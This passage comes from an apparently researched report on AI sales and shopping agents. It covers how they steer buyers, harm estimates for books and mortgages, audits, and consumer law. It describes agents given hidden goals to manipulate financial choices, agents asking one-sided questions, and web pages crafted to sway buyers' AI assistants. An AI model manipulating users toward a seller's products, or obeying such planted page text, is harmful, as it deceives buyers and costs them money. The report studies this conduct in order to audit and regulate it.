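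Automation makes sales conversations cheaper, but it doesn't create more customers or give them more time. About 92 per cent of visitors in Tannenbaum's trial never wrote to the agent. If every shop has an agent, people may ignore them more often, as they learned to ignore banner adverts. Customers also have limited money, so a growing share of one shop's added purchases would have to come from other shops.

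Suppose the kettle shop's agent adds 1,600 sales a month, of which 1,000 would otherwise have gone to a rival. If the rival installs an equally good agent, it wins 1,000 sales in return, and each shop sells only 600 more kettles a month than before either had an agent. Fang and colleagues note that competition could similarly offset the gains they measured once the whole industry adopts the technology. Their experiments could not detect this, because customers who bought after being offered the AI tools made up less than 3 per cent of the platform's active shoppers.

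When sellers compete, their agents' efforts to redirect purchases from one another should cancel out more than their efforts to add new purchases. If every kettle maker pays for promotion, they can't all be recommended first. But if one shop's agent answers a question well enough for someone to buy a kettle they need, a rival's agent doesn't undo that sale. Redirection may also cancel out less when customers talk to a shop's own agent, because they hear from competitors only if they look elsewhere.

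Novelty could also inflate the early results. Fang and colleagues list it as one possible reason for the chatbot's effect, and their experiment lasted only two months. Tannenbaum's trial ran for 153 days and found a 10.0 per cent gain in revenue. Assuming steady traffic, the agent would have had to more than double revenue in the first two weeks to produce that whole gain, so a brief burst of curiosity is unlikely to explain it. The effect could still fade more slowly as people meet the same kind of agent on every site, and Claude lost some of its influence over quiz takers with repeated interactions.

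### When buyers send their own agents

A buyer's AI agent could weaken sellers' influence because it doesn't get tired, can compare many shops and isn't held back by politeness. According to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), such agents are less susceptible to online adverts designed for people. But sellers write the product pages that these agents read, so they may still be able to influence what the agents choose.

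Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much influence a single sentence on such a page can have. They showed language models two closely matched pairs of headphones or two coffee machines and asked which they would recommend to a customer. One product's description included an extra sentence, such as "Only a few left in stock." The researchers then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 per cent above the other's, until the model chose it only half the time. They call this premium the sentence's price-equivalent:

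$$PE = \inf\{g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\}$$

Here $S(g)$ is how often the model picks the product with the extra sentence when that product costs a fraction $g$ more than the other. For headphones priced at $100, a price-equivalent of 20 per cent means the model is as likely to choose the promoted pair at $120 as the other pair at $100.

Across 113,472 trials with seven models, some sentences influenced product choice far more than others. When prices were equal, six of the test conditions looked equally effective because models chose the promoted product at least 95 per cent of the time in each. However, their effects were equivalent to price differences ranging from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent.

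A high price-equivalent isn't always a mistake. If 10,000 people really have bought a product, that is some evidence that it is good, and a careful human shopper might also pay more for it. Paying more because of how a return rate is worded is more clearly a mistake. Saying "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" produced one of the largest premiums, although both give the same information.

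The models were also more likely to choose whichever product was presented first. In the book experiment, putting sponsored titles first had little effect on human readers. Paid placement could therefore become more powerful when software chooses the product, unless its designers correct for this bias.

The experiment had no human shoppers, so it doesn't show whether agents are easier to influence than people. The models also had to answer in one word, without checking reviews or other shops, and the main model, GPT-4o, is old by late-2026 standards. Some models were more easily influenced than others. Jev, a model that gives the probability of each choice instead of writing text, was not swayed by most of the sentences, but it was swayed by the strongest claims about popularity.

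Sellers who try to influence these agents may undo one another's gains. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which specially written web pages got AI search assistants to promote one seller's products and discredit competing products. As more sellers used the technique, the assistants recommended all the products less often.

Influence over buyers' agents could spread widely because many shoppers use the same few agents. Meta's Muse placed 53 per cent of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last week of November 2026, and 80 per cent of all agent orders there went through shops' ordinary web pages. A seller who finds a sentence that sways Muse could influence all of its users without talking to any of them.

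## How much harm do the measured effects imply?

An effect on sales doesn't measure harm, because sales rise whether a purchase helps or hurts the customer. An agent raises sales when it persuades a young father to buy the life insurance he has been putting off, which protects his family, and just as much when it persuades him to take out a loan he can't repay. Fang and colleagues note that higher sales in their own experiments could reflect distorted choices instead of a benefit to customers.

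An effect on choice is closer to what matters, but it isn't the same as harm. In the book experiment, software picked the sponsored titles at random, so the agent probably redirected some readers to books they liked better.

### A simple calculation

A rough estimate of the harm to buyers needs four numbers and an allowance for any good the agent does:

$$H = C \times p \times r \times L - G$$

Here $C$ is the number of conversations that end in a purchase, and $p$ is the share of them in which the agent has instructions to steer. The change in choice, $r$, is the share of buyers in those conversations whom the agent redirects. $L$ is the average loss to a redirected buyer, meaning how much better off she would have been with the product she would otherwise have bought, or with her money if she would otherwise have bought nothing. $G$ is the total gain from better advice.

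| | Cheap book | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that end in a purchase | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share in which the agent steers | 50% | 50% |
| Change in choice | 34.4 points | 10 points |
| Buyers redirected | 172,000 | 500 |
| Loss per redirected buyer | $0.74 | €1,800 a year |
| Harm before subtracting any gain | About $127,000 | €900,000 a year |
| Harm per conversation | 13 cents | €90 a year |

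The numbers of conversations and the 50 per cent are invented. The change in choice for the book comes from the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where the average price was $7.40. The loss of 74 cents assumes that the sponsored book is worth less to the reader than the one she would have picked, by a tenth of the price. That seems reasonable for this experiment, because about 70 per cent of the readers who used the neutral agent preferred a dollar to their free book, and they could hardly have lost more than a dollar by getting a different one. People who spend their own money on a book presumably value it more.

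The mortgage loss estimate comes from Italy, where banks advise borrowers on whether to take a fixed or an adjustable rate and have their own reasons to prefer one or the other. In *The cost of steering in financial markets*, Guiso, Pozzi and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to mortgage data and estimated the average cost of distorted choices at 16 per cent of the annual payment. An earlier version (Pozzi, Mistrulli and colleagues, 2017, last revised in 2020) gives 19 per cent, and puts the cost to "naive" borrowers, those whom a bank can steer, at €2,138 a year. Scaling that down to match the published 16 per cent gives about €1,800.

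This figure averages over all naive borrowers, including any whose choice the bank didn't change, so the loss to a redirected borrower could be larger. It also depends on the model's assumptions about what borrowers would have chosen without steering. No experiment has measured how far an AI agent can redirect mortgage choices. The 10 points are about a third of the shift in the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues.

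The mortgage agent does about seven times as much harm in a year as the book agent, with a hundredth of the conversations, and the borrower's loss recurs until they switch or repay. The book estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The harm falls to $3,700 if the agent changes only 1 per cent of choices, as it might in everyday use, but is about $1.3 million if it changes 34.4 per cent and every redirected reader gets a worthless book.

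Counting the benefit of advice can turn a net harm into a net benefit. If the book agent's help is worth 13 cents a conversation on average, the total harm is zero. In the Italian model, naive borrowers who get no advice choose a fixed rate because it is easier to understand, even when an adjustable one would suit them better. Pozzi and colleagues found that restricting steering would therefore leave households 4 per cent worse off. By their estimates, biased advice is much worse than good advice but slightly better than none. A total can also hide harm to individuals, since a better recommendation for one reader doesn't compensate another who gets a worse one.

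### Measuring the loss per buyer

The loss per redirected buyer is the least certain number in the calculation. A firm can count its conversations, look up its own instructions and run a trial to measure how much customers' choices change, but it can't observe how satisfied a customer would have been with the product she didn't buy.

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss for another kind of deception. In the experiment, 10,000 people in Britain chose headphones, a dash-cam or a cordless vacuum cleaner on a website that resembled Amazon. Each category had five products at the same price, including one that the consumer organisation Which? had advised people not to buy. Some participants saw inflated star ratings and fake reviews for that product. A separate group of 1,000 people saw accurate information about every product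 and stated the most they would pay for each, under rules that gave them no reason to lie.

Combining the two let the researchers put a value on each choice. Together, fake ratings and reviews cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent and moved about 12 in every 100 shoppers to the bad product. If those 12 bore the whole loss, each lost roughly the full price. Most sponsored products are presumably better than one a consumer group warns against, so this loss is probably near the top of the range for ordinary goods. The same method would work for a shopping agent and would replace the invented 74 cents with a measurement.

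### Returns, ratings and regret

Without such a measurement, researchers use signs of dissatisfaction. Disappointed customers don't always return a product or rate it, and only those who realise something went wrong will complain.

Satisfaction with the agent is a particularly poor guide to harm. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imagined decisions with an AI agent. In the financial scenarios, 98 per cent of those who talked to a neutral agent called it helpful, as did 87 per cent of those whose agent was secretly promoting a harmful option and 79 per cent of those whose agent also had a list of psychological tactics.

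The keep-or-cash test in the book experiment is better because it involves a real choice, but it shows only whether the book was worth more than a dollar. Suppose a reader values the sponsored book at $3 and would have valued her own pick at $5. She keeps the sponsored book, and the test misses her $2 loss. Chat agent users rated their experience more highly than search users did, but they were no more confident that their book suited them.

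Regret after learning the truth can overstate harm as well as understate it. Some readers who gave up their book may have liked it but resented being tricked. Other readers may have kept a book that suited them poorly because they still hadn't seen a better one.

All these measures can miss overspending. A customer may love her new sofa and give it five stars, yet pay interest on it for three years. People can also choose expensive credit without complaining about it. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates that most borrowers who turned down a contract with structured payments belonged to groups that would have saved substantially with it. The study also warns that borrowers who save money aren't always better off, since they may value flexibility.

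Lenders and insurers could measure some of the delayed harm directly from their records. Choi and colleagues followed late payments for a year after borrowers spoke to an AI debt collector. A trial of an agent that sells credit could likewise track missed payments, and an insurance trial could track cancelled policies. The losses from a poor mortgage or pension may take much longer to appear, so trials of those products would also need an expert to judge at the time of sale whether the product suited the buyer.

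### Manipulation in financial choices

Recent experiments show that AI agents can influence financial choices, though none measured what buyers lost. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, reported the largest in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial task, people divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in pounds or rupees) between a steady fund and a risky one, then talked to a model that secretly favoured one of them. A control group instead read cards with arguments for one of the funds. Afterwards, participants could stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy.

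The conversations changed more people's minds than the cards did, and led more people to stake their bonus. The model's advantage over the cards was greater in finance than in public policy or health. But neither fund was clearly wrong, so a changed choice wasn't necessarily a loss. The researchers also suggest that people may simply have engaged more with the details when conversing than when reading cards.

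In each scenario, Sabour and colleagues gave people one good option and three harmful ones that were clearly worse, such as products they didn't need. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases after talking to a manipulative agent with a hidden goal. With a neutral agent, the figure is 28 per cent in the paper's results and 36 per cent in its abstract, but the difference is large either way. The manipulative agents also led fewer people to the best option. People switched to it in about 5 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent with the neutral agent. But the purchases were imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own money.

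In both studies, giving the model a hidden goal mattered more than telling it to use manipulative tactics. Sabour and colleagues' agent with a list of psychological tactics did no better at changing decisions than the one with only the goal. In Akbulut and colleagues' financial task, explicit instructions to manipulate helped the model strengthen views people already held, but made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds or staked money. Banning particular tactics might therefore leave much of the influence in place.

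### Who bears the loss?

In the Italian mortgage model, steering costs naive borrowers €2,138 a year but saves sophisticated ones €156. Sophisticated borrowers, who choose for themselves, save money because banks that can steer other customers have less need to adjust interest rates to get the mix of mortgages they want. Pozzi and colleagues estimate that 82 per cent of borrowers who consider only their own bank are naive, compared with 48 per cent of those who shop around. A shopper who consults only a shop's own agent may be in a similar position to borrowers who consider only their own bank.

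Inexperience is a less reliable sign of vulnerability. The larger effect of AI tools on inexperienced customers could mean that they needed more help. In the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, fake reviews did more harm to people who shopped online often, who also spent less time on the task. Distrust gave better protection, with people who didn't trust reviews losing 8 cents per dollar, compared with 13 cents for people who did.

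Financial strain may increase the risk. Sabour and colleagues linked low self-esteem to more harmful financial choices. They found a similar but weaker pattern, which could be due to chance, among unemployed people and people who trusted AI more. They also excluded anyone whose health might make the experiment distressing, which left out some of the people most at risk.

People in debt might also find a machine easier to deal with. In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) had 3,514 Europeans read a telephone conversation about an unpaid bill. By their estimates, 11 per cent of those who read the version with an AI assistant would feel stigmatised, compared with 19 per cent for the human version. Trust was about the same for both. The participants needed no experience of debt, and two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a debt collection company. If the result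 holds for real debtors, they could be more willing to ask for help, but also more willing to discuss a bad loan with an AI agent selling one.

There is very little direct evidence on lonely or young buyers. Someone who talks to an agent every evening gives it more chances to learn about her worries and recommend something for them. That is a reason to study these buyers, but it isn't enough to estimate their losses.

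Steering also hurts rival sellers. In the book example, it moves about $1.3 million of sales from unsponsored titles to sponsored ones, ten times the assumed loss to readers. Most of that is a transfer between sellers, but it rewards publishers for paying the shop instead of finding better books. Buyers may also become wary of honest recommendations and miss good products, a loss the calculation above leaves out. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) describes this effect for fake reviews on Amazon.

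### Is alarm premature?

Some evidence suggests that the harm is limited. Outside experiments, recommendations from general-purpose assistants seem to change browsing by a few percentage points at most, and measured returns and ratings give little sign that customers regret buying through an agent. A commercial motive also doesn't always produce steering. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, telling a model that the platform would benefit from one product, but that it should remain helpful, changed none of 40 recommendations. Recommendations changed only when the model was instructed to ask one-sided questions. Agents also answer questions that would otherwise get no reply, so heavy restrictions could harm buyers more than the steering does.

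But small losses can add up without anyone noticing. At 13 cents a conversation, a billion conversations would cost readers $127 million. With a 1-point change in choice, the total would still be $3.7 million. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation in general may seriously harm society even when the harm to each individual is minor. They also count manipulation as a harm in itself, even if a person ends up with a product she likes, because it bypasses her ability to reason.

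There is less reason to worry about financial harm when people are buying books and kettles. The plausible losses are small, the customer can try another shop next time, and good advice could easily be worth more than the steering costs. With loans, insurance and investments, a few hundred redirected customers can lose more in total than a hundred thousand redirected book buyers. They may not find out for years, so waiting for complaints would be a mistake. The objection that manipulation wrongs people even when they lose nothing applies to both kinds of purchase, regardless of the size of the effects.

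### Separating advice from promotion

Salvi and colleagues suggest that rules could require sellers to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals. Their results support this, since placement alone barely changed what people chose. A shop could therefore sell the first position without steering buyers much, as long as it didn't change the agent's advice.

The separation would have to cover the whole conversation. In *Selective Elicitation*, the recommending model had no information about which product was sponsored. The one-sided question still steered its recommendation, because its only information about the shopper was their reply.

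Separation also works better than removing advice altogether. The Italian results suggest that buyers can end up worse off if they lose biased advice and get nothing in its place. Pozzi and colleagues estimate that an education campaign that halved the number of naive borrowers would save the average household €517 a year, but would cost already sophisticated borrowers €246. Making it easier to change banks would benefit both naive and sophisticated borrowers. A comparable measure for shopping agents would let customers take their questions and preferences to a rival's agent.

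Teaching people to recognise a trick can help as well. In Akesson and colleagues' experiment, a warning with tips on spotting fake reviews reduced the loss by 44 per cent. Nobody has shown that similar tips work against an AI agent that praises one product and finds fault with the rest.

### Auditing the instructions

An auditor can catch an order to promote particular products by reading the shop's instructions to its agent. This is the easiest check, and it would have caught every persuasive agent in the book experiment. But an agent can also learn to steer customers from training that rewards sales, and its instructions may then show no sign of this. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, 8.8 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic even though nobody had told it to use one.

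Auditors therefore need to test what agents do, and checking the final recommendation isn't enough. *Selective Elicitation* gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Two simulated shoppers both say truthfully that comfort matters more to them than battery life, and both get the more comfortable pair. That is the right choice for one shopper, but the second cares most about a third feature, which the agent never asked about and on which the less comfortable pair is much better. The two conversations are identical, so an auditor couldn't tell from them which shopper got the wrong pair.

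An AI judge in the same study checked 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions. It found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although five were clearly poor for the shopper. It flagged all 20 conversations when it checked whether the question covered the main differences between the products. An audit should therefore examine the questions as well as the advice.

Each agent will also need more than one test. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit using 117 real shopping questions, notes that chatbots can recommend different products when someone repeats the same request. It recommends testing the websites consumers use, because the same models may give different results when developers connect to them directly. According to the study, ChatGPT already has strict obligations to deal with systemic risks, including risks to consumers.

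### A duty to recommend what suits the customer

A suitability duty addresses the loss per buyer directly, because it rules out the worst matches between buyer and product, whatever the seller's motive. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) goes further, proposing that conversational agents be treated as fiduciaries, who must put the user's interests first. According to the paper, this duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. If it did, an agent would have to disclose a conflict of interest, and could refuse to advise if the conflict was serious enough. For example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding to a user who asked about business loans.

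Financial firms' existing duties still apply when software does the selling. Insurers and brokers in the European Union must offer policies consistent with the customer's stated needs. In Britain, the Consumer Duty has required financial firms since July 2023 to avoid causing foreseeable harm to ordinary customers. Such duties have had mixed success with human sellers, partly because many of their conversations went unrecorded. A text agent leaves a complete record, which should make its advice easier to check.

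Extending a full suitability duty to everyday purchases such as kettles would probably cost more than it saved. The duty makes most sense for products that are expensive, hard to judge and difficult to cancel.

### What the law says about manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, to distort behaviour. It applies only where the system causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An agent that pushed indebted people into ruinous loans could well meet that test, but one that cost each reader 74 cents probably wouldn't. The Act's preamble does, however, include harm that builds up over time.

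The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead the average consumer to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and it gives vulnerable groups special protection. Britain has similar rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, its competition authority has been able to fine firms that break these rules up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

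In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Under the commission's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial. In principle, that makes the US standard better suited than Article 5 to steering at scale.

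All these consumer laws already ban false claims and invented shortages, but selective truth is harder to deal with. If a labelled agent accurately lists the faults of four novels and leaves out those of the fifth, a regulator may struggle to prove that it misled anyone.
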